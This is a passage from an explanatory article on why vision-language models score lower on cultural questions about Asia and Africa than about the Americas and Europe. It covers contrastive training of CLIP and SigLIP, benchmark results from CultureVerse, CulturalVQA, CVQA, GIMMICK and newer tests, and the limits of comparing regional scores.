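# Regional disparities in vision-language models' cultural understanding, and the role of Western-centric web data

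## How vision-language models learn, and what is tested as cultural understanding

A vision-language model (VLM) processes images and text together, for example to name the building in a photograph or answer a question about a meal. Developers train VLMs mostly on pictures and text from the web. Researchers have repeatedly reported that these models handle material from the Americas and Europe better than material from Asia and Africa. They usually attribute this to the training data, which heavily overrepresents English and richer countries relative to their share of the world's population.

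In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of SigLIP, a Google model that matches pictures with captions, on photographs of landmarks. A version trained only on English captions labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and the cathedral of São Paulo as the Notre-Dame Basilica of Montreal. A version trained on captions in all languages identified the Milad Tower correctly. These examples are hand-picked, and the experiment's measured results come later, but they raise the question of how a model comes to make such errors.

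### Learning from image-text pairs

SigLIP learns from image-text pairs, each made up of an image on a web page and the text found beside it. The text is usually alt-text, a short description that the page's author adds for people who cannot see the image. Alt-text is not written for training models, and much of it is poor. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that many "titles" in an existing collection of 100 million photographs were camera file names. Keeping only photographs with a real title or description in English left 15 million.

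That paper introduced CLIP, OpenAI's model and the predecessor of SigLIP. The team gathered 400 million new image-text pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The core of the query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so English influenced what CLIP was trained on even before any pairs were filtered.

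Filtering narrows the data further. English-only filtering discards pairs with non-English captions, and the original SigLIP used only English pairs. Similarity filtering keeps only pairs whose image and caption an existing model scores as a good match, and is called CLIP filtering when that model is CLIP.

CLIP and SigLIP are contrastive models, which learn to place an image and its caption close together in a shared numerical space. They do not generate text. At each training step, the computer draws a batch of image-caption pairs, about 16,000 in the experiments of Pouget and colleagues. An image encoder turns each image into a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The computer then compares every image in the batch with every caption, about 250 million combinations, of which only 16,000 are true pairs. It adjusts both encoders slightly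 to make the true pairs more similar and the rest less similar.

A formula called the loss measures how far the model still is from that goal. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, proposed the one that gives SigLIP its name:

$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\left(1+\exp\left(-z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\right)\right)$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, and $y_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$. The encoders' outputs are rescaled to length 1, so the product $x_i\cdot y_j$ runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The label $z_{ij}$ equals 1 if the image and the caption belong together and −1 if they do not. The temperature $t$ stretches the similarity and the bias $b$ shifts it; the model learns both numbers along with everything else. (Zhai and colleagues print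 the formula with the opposite sign before $b$, but their code uses the sign given here, and only this sign fits their starting values.)

Those starting values are $t=10$ and $b=-10$. Before training, the similarity of any image to any caption is near 0, so the term in the inner brackets is about −10. This gives each combination a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 of being a true pair, a sensible first guess when only one caption in 16,000 fits. Each false combination then adds almost nothing to the loss and each true pair adds about 10, so the early adjustments mostly pull true pairs together. Without the bias, the thousands of false combinations for each image would outweigh the one true pair.

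In CLIP's loss, the captions in a batch compete for each image and the images compete for each caption, whereas SigLIP's loss scores each image-caption combination independently. The difference hardly matters here. Under either loss, a model learns the name of a thing only from captions that contain the name, and every pair in the data carries the same weight. If pairs about Toronto greatly outnumber pairs about Tehran, Toronto shapes the finished model more. The usual explanation of the regional gap relies on this mechanism, which seems plausible, but the formula doesn't show how large the effect is.

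The label on the tower comes from zero-shot classification, which means labelling images without training for that particular task. The tester writes out the possible labels, often inside a template such as "A photo of a …", and runs them through the text encoder. The model's answer is the label whose embedding is closest to that of the image. Pouget and colleagues used the English names of 884 landmarks in 84 countries, and the model could only answer with one of those names. The embedding of the Tehran photograph was closer to that of "CN Tower" than to that of "Milad Tower". Two different faults could produce this error, and the wrong label alone is not enough to tell which one did. The image encoder may give all tall towers with a pod near the top similar embeddings, or the text encoder may embed the words "Milad Tower" poorly.

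### Adding a language model

Most people know VLMs as chatbots that answer questions about pictures. These generative VLMs usually include the image encoder from a contrastive model. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent designs have gradually converged on feeding the output of a pretrained image encoder into a pretrained large language model.

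Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), is a typical vision-language model with three parts. The image encoder starts from the published weights of SigLIP 2. A small connecting network compresses each block of two by two image patches into one "visual token", a list of numbers the same length as the lists the language model uses to represent pieces of words. The language model, from the Qwen3 series, takes the visual tokens and the user's question as input and writes the answer piece by piece. In the first stage of joint training, the developers trained only the connecting network. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, and later on longer documents and videos.

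Because the parts have separate histories, a regional skew can get in at several points.

Regional disparities can arise in the vision encoder. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If the encoder gives two kinds of wedding dress nearly the same embedding, the language model has little information to distinguish them. Companies also reuse each other's encoders. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, drew on billions of images with alt-text in 109 languages, but took 90% of the image-text pairs from English web pages to balance English and multilingual test results. Developers who start from SigLIP 2 inherit that choice, though further training can change its effects.

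Captions can also introduce regional skew. Qwen3-VL's web captions are mostly Chinese and English, and its developers had another model rewrite them into fuller descriptions based on the image and the original text. Rewriting can rescue a useless caption, but a model that does not recognize a local dish may well replace its name with "a plate of food". The developers also sampled prominent things most heavily, kept a smaller share of obscure ones for coverage, and searched for more images of thinly covered kinds. Some of these steps would widen a regional skew and others would narrow it, so the net effect cannot be worked out just from knowing that the data came from the web.

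The language model adds a skew of its own, since it is trained on enormous amounts of text before it is given any pictures. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured how much of a VLM's apparent learning can come from text alone by replacing the image with a plain grey one and checking how much worse the model then predicted the accompanying text. In small models trained without a separate image encoder, the training loss on pictures of documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52, but removing the image never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement was in language. The result depends on the design, since with a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, using the real image instead of the grey one cut the loss on the same kind of picture by almost half. The study did not test cultural understanding, but it shows that a model can get better at answering questions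 about pictures while hardly using them. A question about a festival, for example, may be answerable from the words alone.

Ge and colleagues also note that some production models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, now drop the separate encoder and feed image patches straight to the language model. Such models do not inherit skew from a contrastive encoder's weights, but they can still acquire it from their image-text training data, which may have a larger effect on them.

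"Western-centric data" can refer to the pictures, the captions or the text used to train the language model, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. Many papers do not distinguish between them. *CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), for example, attributes failures of cultural understanding partly to pictures that leave out local artefacts and partly to text that is mostly English, but it offers this as background and does not measure either cause.

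### What counts as a cultural question

Tests of cultural understanding in VLMs mainly measure knowledge. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture in language technology, sorts the field into nine abilities. The one that concerns images is the ability to know, recall, understand and use visual knowledge about a culture. Sharing a culture's values is a separate ability with its own tests.

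Cultural understanding is usually tested with visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about an image. Liu and colleagues built a large VQA benchmark, CultureVerse, with questions at three levels. First-level questions ask the model to name what it sees ("What dish is in the image?"). Second-level questions ask about the history, use or significance of something in the image without naming it, so the model must recognise it and recall something about it. Third-level questions describe a situation and ask for a fitting choice.

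The examples that motivate such tests mostly concern cultural meaning. The eagle is the emblem of the United States, the lotus stands for purity in India, and the "OK" sign made with thumb and forefinger is friendly in North America but offensive in Brazil and Turkey. A model could label all three pictures correctly and still badly mislead a user about what they mean.

The benchmarks test something more modest. CultureVerse's 19,682 concepts fall into 15 categories, such as food, festivals and landmarks, and its makers dropped concepts too abstract to photograph. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) presents CulturalVQA, which covers food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. Some of its questions ask for more than a name. One asks at which famous event people often eat a certain dish (Oktoberfest), and another asks what the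 feather on a man's head means (he is a chief). But over half begin with "What", and these often ask for the name of a garment or a festival.

Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, object that this reduces culture to its coarsest layer. They compare the questions about a picture of a Philippine rice cake in CVQA, another widely used benchmark, with those a scholar of visual culture might ask. The CVQA questions cover the cake's name and when people sell it, but not its religious significance, who usually makes or eats it, or whether it comes from a home kitchen or a factory. Yadav and colleagues also found little agreement among benchmarks on categories. CVQA has ten and CulturalVQA five, and CVQA adapted its list from a general question-answering test unrelated to culture.

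*VULCA-Bench* (2026) tries to test deeper levels of cultural understanding, from perception up to interpretation, using 7,410 pairs of an image and a written art critique from eight traditions. In its pilot experiments, models failed systematically at the higher levels, in ways that standard benchmarks miss. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) argues that every existing cultural benchmark tests whether models recognize objects, places and practices, and that none tests how culture shapes what people think and how they deal with one another. This is slightly too broad, given CultureVerse's situation questions, but it is true of most benchmarks. A high score on most of these tests therefore means that a model knows what things are called and some facts about them.

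Contrastive models are tested on an even narrower set of tasks because they cannot generate text. Researchers have them classify landmarks or household goods from many countries zero-shot, or match images to captions.

The answer format also matters. In a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25% on average, and the difficulty depends on the wrong options. "Jebena", the Ethiopian coffee pot, is easy to pick out beside three kinds of hat but hard beside three other coffee pots. Awal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models to answer in their own words. The reference answers average 1.73 words, and the people who wrote them were told to use the local term where there is one, such as "naan" rather than "Indian bread".

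Awal and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to compare each open-ended response with the reference answers, since plain word matching marks too many correct answers as wrong. GPT-4's judgments matched those of human graders 73% to 79% of the time, depending on which VLM had written the answers, so about one in four differed from the human grade. If GPT-4's errors are equally common for all countries, they do little harm to a comparison. But if it is worse at recognising a variant spelling of a Rwandan dance than of a German dress, its errors add to the difference that the test is supposed to measure.

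### Countries in place of cultures

These tests all measure culture indirectly. Awal and colleagues say they use a country as a proxy for a cultural group, and nearly everyone in the field uses either the country or its main language this way. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed over 90 papers on language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Of these papers, 37 used region as a proxy, 35 used language, and 17 used both.

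Researchers use countries as proxies for cultures partly for convenience, since it is much simpler to recruit annotators from Nigeria than from each of the many peoples who live there. They also expect people within a country to have a lot in common. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate images from text, chose its countries on the premise that people within one share a good deal of common knowledge and many unspoken norms. This premise allows a test to have correct answers. CulturalVQA's annotators, for example, wrote questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders hard. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, accepts that proxies are partly unavoidable but warns against taking them for the whole of a culture, and Pouget and colleagues concede that their own experiments mainly compare countries,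 regions and income groups.

Researchers can also define cultural groups by language, alone or together with country. CVQA labels its questions by both country and language, so *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts Amharic-speaking and Oromo-speaking Ethiopia as two cultures. For some analyses, the study also pools all the Spanish-language questions into one group, regardless of country.

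Most of the main results are regional gaps, meaning the difference in percentage points between a model's scores for two groups of countries on the same test. For example, a hypothetical model that correctly answered 80% of the questions about one region and 65% of those about another would have a gap of 15 points.

The size of a regional gap depends on how countries are grouped, and studies group them differently. CulturalVQA chose its 11 countries by the cultural zones of the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One of these zones, "African-Islamic", puts Iran and Turkey together with Ethiopia, Nigeria and Rwanda, whereas a grouping by continent would put Iran in Asia. GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, has six regions (Europe, the Americas, Africa, West Asia, East Asia and Southeast Asia) and none for South Asia. CultureVerse uses five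 continents and merges North and South America, so the United States and Bolivia share one score. It also gathers its concepts country by country, so a continent with many countries supplies more questions. Two of these studies may therefore both place "Asia" behind "the Americas" without having found the same result.

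## Benchmark scores by region

### CultureVerse

Liu and colleagues tested 16 VLMs on CultureVerse, their benchmark covering 188 countries and territories. They reported that all the models understood the cultures of the Americas best, those of Europe and Oceania next, and those of Asia and Africa worst. The scores broadly support this ranking but don't fit it neatly, and most of the gaps are modest.

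Liu and colleagues could afford to test so many countries because GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, automated most of the dataset's construction. GPT-4o listed up to ten famous cultural concepts from each of a country's Wikipedia articles. The team kept the concepts that appeared at least twice in a country's articles, and GPT-4o removed those that were abstract or common to many countries, such as pork. For each of the remaining 19,682 concepts, the team took five pictures from Google Images and set the first aside for the test. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Ten hired annotators checked the test questions and judged between 93% and 99% of GPT-4o's answers correct, depending on the type of question. The team fixed or dropped the rest. The final test has 31,382 questions about 11,085 of the concepts.

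The questions about Pha That Luang, a Buddhist monument in Laos, illustrate the three types. For recognition, the model has to pick the monument's name from a list that also contains Wat Arun, Angkor Wat and the Shwedagon Pagoda. For knowledge, it has to pick the king who had the monument rebuilt. For the scene question, it has to pick what a user at a festival there might see, and the correct one of the four options is a parade with traditional music and dance. Somebody who had never heard of the monument could probably guess that. All 16 models did best on the scene questions, and GPT-4o got 96% of them right.

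Because the concepts came from Wikipedia, their number varies widely between countries. India has 1,430 and the United States 1,411, while Nigeria has 78, Rwanda 7 and Chad 2. African countries together have about 1,860, less than a tenth of the total, and one in seven of those is from Egypt.

Fourteen of the tested models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and two are proprietary. All date from 2023 or 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

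| Model | Americas | Oceania | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 63.3 | 60.4 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| Phi-3-Vision 4B | 67.8 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 80.7 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 80.9 | 79.3 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.6 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 90.2 | 88.7 |

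The top and bottom of the ranking mostly hold across the 16 models. The Americas scored highest for 14 of them, and the lowest score was always for Africa (nine models) or Asia (seven models). Twelve models scored higher on Oceania than on Europe, which contradicts the ranking if "Europe and Oceania" is meant as an order. Among the individual exceptions, Qwen2-VL 72B scored higher on Africa than on Europe, and GPT-4o scored higher on Asia than on Oceania.

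On average, the models scored six points higher on the Americas than on Africa. The gap ranged from 2.2 points for GPT-4o to 8.4 points. Scores varied far more between models than between these two continents. On Africa alone, they ranged from 48% for the weakest model to 89% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's regional gap is small in percentage points, but its error rates differ by about the same proportion as those of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a much weaker model. GPT-4o got 9.1% of the questions about the Americas wrong and 11.3% of those about Africa, about a quarter more. LLaVA-1.5 7B got 36.7% and 44.4% wrong, about a fifth more. As a model's accuracy approaches 100% in every region, the gap in percentage points shrinks even if the ratio between its error rates stays the same. GPT-4o also had the advantage of answering questions it had written itself.

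Liu and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to training data. They argue that English dominates this data and that English material centres on the Global North, so models learn disproportionately about Western culture. For Asia and Africa, they point to a shortage of digitized text in English. They also argue that North America is easier for models because it has few countries and a relatively homogeneous culture, while Asia has many distinct cultures whose differences the models fail to capture.

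The study did not measure the models' training data, so all of this is conjecture. Extra training on CultureVerse's pictures raised the scores of the models that received it, but this shows only that they could learn the missing facts, not why the facts were missing.

The United States and Canada supply only about 44% of the benchmark's concepts for the Americas. The rest come from Latin America and the Caribbean, including 524 from Mexico and 239 from Brazil. North America's homogeneity therefore cannot easily explain the Americas' whole lead, unless the models did far better on the United States than on its southern neighbours. Oceania better fits the explanation based on English. About three quarters of its concepts come from Australia and New Zealand, which would explain why most models score higher on Oceania than on Europe despite Oceania's small population. Language would then matter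 more than being Western, since Europe is just as Western but mostly not English-speaking.

Diversity within Asia is a weak explanation for its benchmark scores on its own, because a question about a Lao monument does not get harder when Asia also contains Japan and Pakistan. Diversity could matter if a fixed amount of training data has to cover more cultures, but the cause would then still be a shortage of data for each culture.

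### Questions written by people

CulturalVQA produced much larger gaps. Awal and colleagues had people from the 11 countries it covers write 2,378 open-ended questions about pictures from web pages. The annotators skipped about a fifth of the pictures because they found them irrelevant or unfamiliar. The table shows the scores of GPT-4o and of InternVL 1.5, the open-weight model with the highest average.

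| Country | InternVL 1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.4 | 66.8 |
| Canada | 67.5 | 72.0 |
| Brazil | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| India | 53.9 | 69.7 |
| China | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| Germany | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Turkey | 41.4 | 59.9 |
| Iran | 30.4 | 57.4 |
| Ethiopia | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| Rwanda | 28.7 | 46.4 |
| Nigeria | 33.9 | 43.3 |

InternVL and GPT-4o both averaged 69% on the two North American countries. On the five countries of the African-Islamic zone, InternVL averaged 32% and GPT-4o 53%, a regional gap of 37 points for InternVL and 17 for GPT-4o.

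GPT-4o scored highest on Brazil, higher on India than on the United States, and higher on China than on Germany, so the scores do not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. Awal and colleagues suspect that the Brazilian questions were easier because many required only a coarse look at the picture. A text-only model also did unusually well on Brazil when they gave it the question and the labels that Google Lens, an image-search tool, attached to the picture.

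The human baseline partly controls for such differences. For 1,455 questions with at least three human answers, Awal and colleagues graded each person's answer against the others, using the same method as for the models. People from Iran scored over 80%, compared with 62% for people from Nigeria and 56% for people from Rwanda. The models' trouble with Nigeria and Rwanda may therefore come partly from questions on which people there also disagree, perhaps because each country contains several cultures.

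Relative to this baseline, the gap between countries remains, but their order changes. GPT-4o scored less than 7 points below humans on the United States and Canada, and more than 13 points below on Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia. It scored higher on India than on the United States, but further below people who know the culture. Its score on Rwanda was among its worst, but only about ten points below the human score.

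Awal and colleagues also plotted the scores by model release date and found that those for non-Western countries had risen steeply since January 2024, in large part because of proprietary models. Open-weight models had improved on both North America and the African-Islamic countries, but the gap had barely narrowed. BLIP-2, from 2023, scored 38 points lower on the African-Islamic countries than on North America, and InternVL 1.5, which was considerably better overall, still scored 37 points lower.

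*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu et al., 2024) is a larger set of human-written questions. Its 10,374 multiple-choice questions cover 30 countries and 31 languages, with at least 200 questions for each of 39 country-language pairs. The annotators were fluent speakers, and about 89% of them had lived in the country for over 16 years. They wrote each question in the local language and translated it into English. The researchers urged them to use their own photographs, so that the pictures would not already be in the models' web training data.

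GPT-4o answered 75.4% of the questions correctly in English and Gemini 1.5 Flash 66.9%, while the best open-weight model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, answered 49.6%. LLaVA scored higher on most standard English visual question-answering tests, so the cultural content seems to have been part of the difficulty. It scored 61% on questions about Brazil and 40% on questions about Mongolia; random guessing would score 25%.

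The local-language versions of the questions roughly separate a model's knowledge of a culture from its command of the language. LLaVA's average score dropped from 49.6% to 35.5% when the questions were in the local language, and its score on Mongolia dropped to 28%, barely above guessing. A weak open-weight model of that time would therefore have served a Mongolian user badly, because its cultural knowledge and its command of the language were both poor. GPT-4o's average dropped by only one point, and Gemini's went up.

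Where the photographs came from made little difference. LLaVA scored 48.8% on the annotators' own pictures and 49.7% on pictures from the web, and CLIP, which matches the question and each answer to the picture, scored 41.2% and 43.1%. Without the answer options, LLaVA's average fell from 49.6% to 30%.

CVQA cannot measure the gap between the West and other regions as the other benchmarks do. Romero and colleagues concede that it lacks an English-centric baseline, such as questions about the United States. They also warn that comparing countries may not be fair, since some groups of annotators wrote simpler questions than others. CVQA provides better evidence that models struggle with particular languages than that they favour a particular region.

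### UNESCO heritage

All these tests depend on what web pages, Wikipedia or annotators offer. *GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), which covers 144 countries, instead starts from UNESCO's official records of intangible heritage. These describe 728 rituals, crafts, festivals and similar practices, with photographs and videos. The test uses UNESCO's six regions, one of which combines Western Europe and North America. That region has 149 of the practices, compared with 73 in sub-Saharan Africa and 226 in Asia and the Pacific.

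In the hardest of the benchmark's six tasks, models answer questions about photographs without being given answer options. GPT-4o drafted 17,369 questions from the UNESCO texts, and automatic filters cut them to 9,900. Annotators from all six regions then reviewed 4,114 of these and approved 2,233 in two rounds. A model's answer counted as correct only if it began with the reference answer, which is often a rare local term.

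Under that rule, the largest open-weight models, with 72 to 78 billion parameters, averaged 24.0% on Western Europe and North America and 9.3% on sub-Saharan Africa. The 14.7-point gap is similar in percentage points to GPT-4o's in CulturalVQA but proportionally much larger, since these models' accuracy on Western questions was more than two and a half times their accuracy on African ones. GPT-4o did best, with 31.6% on the West and 25.4% overall. Schneider and colleagues worried that the strict rule penalised misspelt local names, so they had GPT-4o regrade the answers more leniently. The scores rose, but the regional pattern remained.

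Larger models tended to have smaller gaps relative to their Western scores, though the gap did not always shrink with size. Proprietary models had the smallest gaps. Scores also varied by type of heritage, with proprietary models answering 30% of food questions correctly but only 10% of festival questions and 8% of ritual questions.

The gap nearly vanished when the models only had to identify where a practice comes from, which a model can do without being able to answer questions about the practice. Given the practice's name, its photographs or both, the models chose among four countries in the same region. Large models chose correctly about 90% of the time, with minimal differences between regions. When the options were regions instead of countries, the ranking mostly reversed, and the models scored lower on the West than on any other region. Schneider and colleagues suggest that non-Western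 practices have more distinctive looks and names.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that regional differences shrink on less complex tasks. The results for questions about origin fit this conclusion, but those for naming and describing practices complicate it. Naming a practice was harder than describing one, with scores 10 to 20 points lower, but regional differences in naming were minor. They were larger in describing, where GPT-4o scored 53.7 out of 100 on the West and 43.7 on sub-Saharan Africa. Difficulty alone therefore does not predict where a gap appears. Exact names may be so hard that models fail for every region, which would leave little room for a gap.

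GPT-4o's regional gap varies just as much between benchmarks. It scored 2 points lower on Africa than on the Americas in CultureVerse, 17 points lower on African-Islamic countries than on North America in CulturalVQA, and 10 points lower on sub-Saharan Africa than on the West when describing UNESCO practices. The benchmarks group countries differently, which accounts for some of the variation, but their tasks also differ.

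### Models of 2025 and 2026

The scores so far are for models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them. Two benchmarks published in 2026 include newer models, and both are much harder than CultureVerse.

*MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) uses videos instead of photographs. Local experts in 18 places chose 540 videos about sports, food, festivals, rituals, tourism and education, ranging from a minute to over an hour long. They wrote 2,400 questions, each in the language of its video, and designed them so that a single frame, the sound alone or general knowledge would not be enough to answer them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers with partial credit.

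Local people, who could search the web but not use a language model, averaged 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 45%, and GPT-5 scored 42%. Both models date from 2025. Human scores were between 90% and 98% everywhere, so differences in how hard the questions were for local people cannot explain the much wider regional differences in the models' scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on Korea (64%), followed by Indonesia (56%), the United Kingdom (54%) and France (53%). It did worst on the Telugu and Tamil questions from southern India (28% and 32%). It also scored low on Taiwan (40%) and Russia (36%), and about the same on Egypt (48%) as on Germany (49%). With about 130 questions per place, a ten-point difference between two places could be chance, but the gap between Korea and southern India is too large for that.

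India is the most informative case because it appears five times, each time in a different language. Gemini scored 48% on the English set, 42% on Hindi, 39% on Marathi, 32% on Tamil and 28% on Telugu, while people scored at least 93% on all five. A single score for India would hide this 20-point spread, which is wider than the gap between most countries. But the five sets use different videos, so the spread could come from the languages, the regional cultures shown, or both.

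Singh and colleagues suggest that the differences may follow how common a language and its culture are in the training data, and they regard their results as evidence of a Western and English-centric bias. They did not examine any training data either. Their division of languages into high-resource and low-resource does not fit the scores well. They classify Russian as high-resource and Arabic as low-resource, yet Gemini scored 12 points higher on the Egyptian questions than on the Russian ones. Korea and Indonesia have the highest scores, which is also hard to reconcile with a Western bias. MINERVA-Cultural has no question set from sub-Saharan Africa or the United States, so it cannot test the main comparison in the older studies.

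The other new benchmark, *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), tests social norms with 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in a pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi fish in one image and three in the other. The first gift is offensive, because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", and the second is harmless. The model sees one image at a time, along with the name of the country, and classifies the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 11% of the time.

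Image generators made or edited about 93% of the images, because photographs of people following or breaking such norms are rare on the web. Annotators from the 16 countries judged every pair, and about 39% of their judgements passed the quality checks. The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right. GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, and GPT-4o, which had scored about 90% on every continent in CultureVerse, got 16.3%.

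Models scored lowest on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and higher on Western Europe and South America. For each country, Yerukola and colleagues also counted how many of the 21 models scored below their own average. Seventeen models did so on Kenya and India, 16 on Indonesia, and 15 on China, Peru, Vietnam and the United States, compared with only three to six on Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France.

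The authors describe this as a gap between the Global South and the West, and think it probably reflects an imbalance in the training data, which they did not measure. The list only partly fits that description. The United States is among the harder countries, alongside China, and Egypt is among the easier ones, alongside France. The US result is based on only 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam, so it may not mean much. The count also gives equal weight to all 21 models, six of which did worse overall than guessing. The count is better evidence about Kenya and India, where nearly every model had trouble, than about the countries in between.

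Regional differences persist in these newer models, but it is less clear whether they have shrunk, because none of these six studies reran an older benchmark on models from 2026. MINERVA-Cultural does compare two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same questions. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 16% on the four Western European sets and 8% on the five Indian ones, while its successor, Qwen3-VL, averaged 26% and 19%. The gap hardly changed in percentage points, from about 8 to about 7, but the Indian score rose from half of the European one to nearly three quarters.

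The stronger models in the same test had wider gaps in points, about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for GPT-5, but their Indian scores were around 70% of their European ones. A better model can therefore score higher in every region and widen the gap in points while narrowing it in proportion. Any claim about whether the gap has shrunk needs to specify which measure it uses.

Rerunning the older tests would be of limited help. GPT-4o's scores on CultureVerse were already within about two points of equal across continents, so a 2026 model would presumably show almost no gap. That result would say little about the model's grasp of less famous things, because CultureVerse consists of concepts prominent enough for Wikipedia and its test uses the more common ones. On questions that local people wrote to be difficult, the differences between places were larger than those CultureVerse showed for the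 best model of 2024.

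## What regional benchmark scores can and cannot show

A model that scores lower on Africa than on the Americas may know less about Africa, or the questions about Africa may be harder. Exam designers face the same problem, and their standard check, differential item functioning, looks for questions that two groups of equal ability do not answer equally well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, explains why this check is difficult to apply to language models. The groups must be matched on ability, but a model's overall performance changes with the language of the test, so "equal ability" has no clear meaning. Regional benchmarks are even harder to check because each region has different questions, whereas a translated test repeats the same ones.

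A question may be hard for a model because few web pages mention its subject. No benchmark can hold that constant across regions, because it is the suspected cause of the gap. A question may also be hard for people from the culture it concerns. A comparison between regions is fair if the questions about each place are about equally easy for people from that place. If a model still does worse on some places with such questions, it serves the people there worse, whatever the cause.

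### Choosing concepts, questions and pictures

CultureVerse has the widest coverage but the least control over difficulty. Liu and colleagues include a concept only if it appears at least twice in the Wikipedia articles about its country, which is easier to meet for a country with many articles. The long list for the United States therefore probably includes much more obscure concepts than the two for Chad. Testing only the more common concepts reduced this effect. Any remaining effect makes the questions about thinly covered countries too easy.

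GPT-4o's role in writing the questions probably has a similar effect. It wrote an introduction to each concept without consulting outside sources, then based the knowledge and scene questions on that introduction. Sometimes it refused, and the concept got no question of that type. Human annotators could correct wrong answers, but they did not add questions about facts GPT-4o lacked. The test therefore leaves out many of those facts, and other models trained on similar data probably lack many of them too.

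The wrong options vary in difficulty too. A model has to distinguish Florence Cathedral from the cathedrals of Milan and Siena and from St Peter's Basilica. For Pha That Luang in Laos, the wrong options are Angkor Wat and two other monuments in neighbouring countries, all more famous than Pha That Luang. A model that recognises those three can find the right answer by elimination, even if its training data included no images of the Lao monument.

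CultureVerse's use of search results as pictures is a smaller worry. Its annotators found that 99.5% of them matched the concept. A top search result is probably a typical view that appears on many web pages, and so closer to the training data than a visitor's snapshot, but CVQA's comparison of private and web photographs suggests that this matters little. For CulturalVQA, Awal and colleagues used CLIP to discard irrelevant pictures. They saw little risk of Western bias in this, since their pool of pictures was already about culture, and the filter had 92% precision and 96% recall. The filter could still be biased if its accuracy varies by country. If CLIP recognises fewer Rwandan things than German ones, the filter would keep the Rwandan pictures that models find easiest.

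These choices mostly favour less documented regions, although the wrong options could either raise or lower those regions' scores. The scores may therefore understate the gap.

### Annotators and local people

Questions written by people avoid GPT-4o's blind spots, but the CVQA paper warns that some groups of writers may set harder questions than others. Awal and colleagues looked for this in CulturalVQA, using question length as a rough measure of difficulty. For most models, length and score were only weakly correlated across countries (between −0.3 and 0.3). For GPT-4o and Gemini the correlation averaged −0.52, so these two models tended to do worse on countries with longer questions. They also found almost no relation between a country's number of reference answers and its score.

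These checks are weak. With only eleven countries, a correlation of 0.3 could easily arise by chance, and question length is a poor measure of difficulty. "What is this dance called?" is short, but few outsiders could answer it.

Local people's scores are a better check, but CultureVerse has none. Its annotators verified the answers with search engines, which doesn't show how many Laotians would know them. Awal and colleagues compared human and model scores on CulturalVQA country by country. The correlation was low for the open-weight models, between 0.1 and 0.4. For GPT-4o it was 0.75, so variation in the human scores statistically accounts for more than half of the variation in its scores between countries.

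Some countries may have had harder or more ambiguous questions, and the best model may have been good enough for its scores to reflect this. Alternatively, the grading may be at fault, since GPT-4 graded both people and models against the same kind of reference answers. In either case, the test explains some of the variation in GPT-4o's scores between countries, but not all of it, because GPT-4o still trailed local people by more on Iran or Ethiopia than on Canada.

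### Multiple choice and open answers

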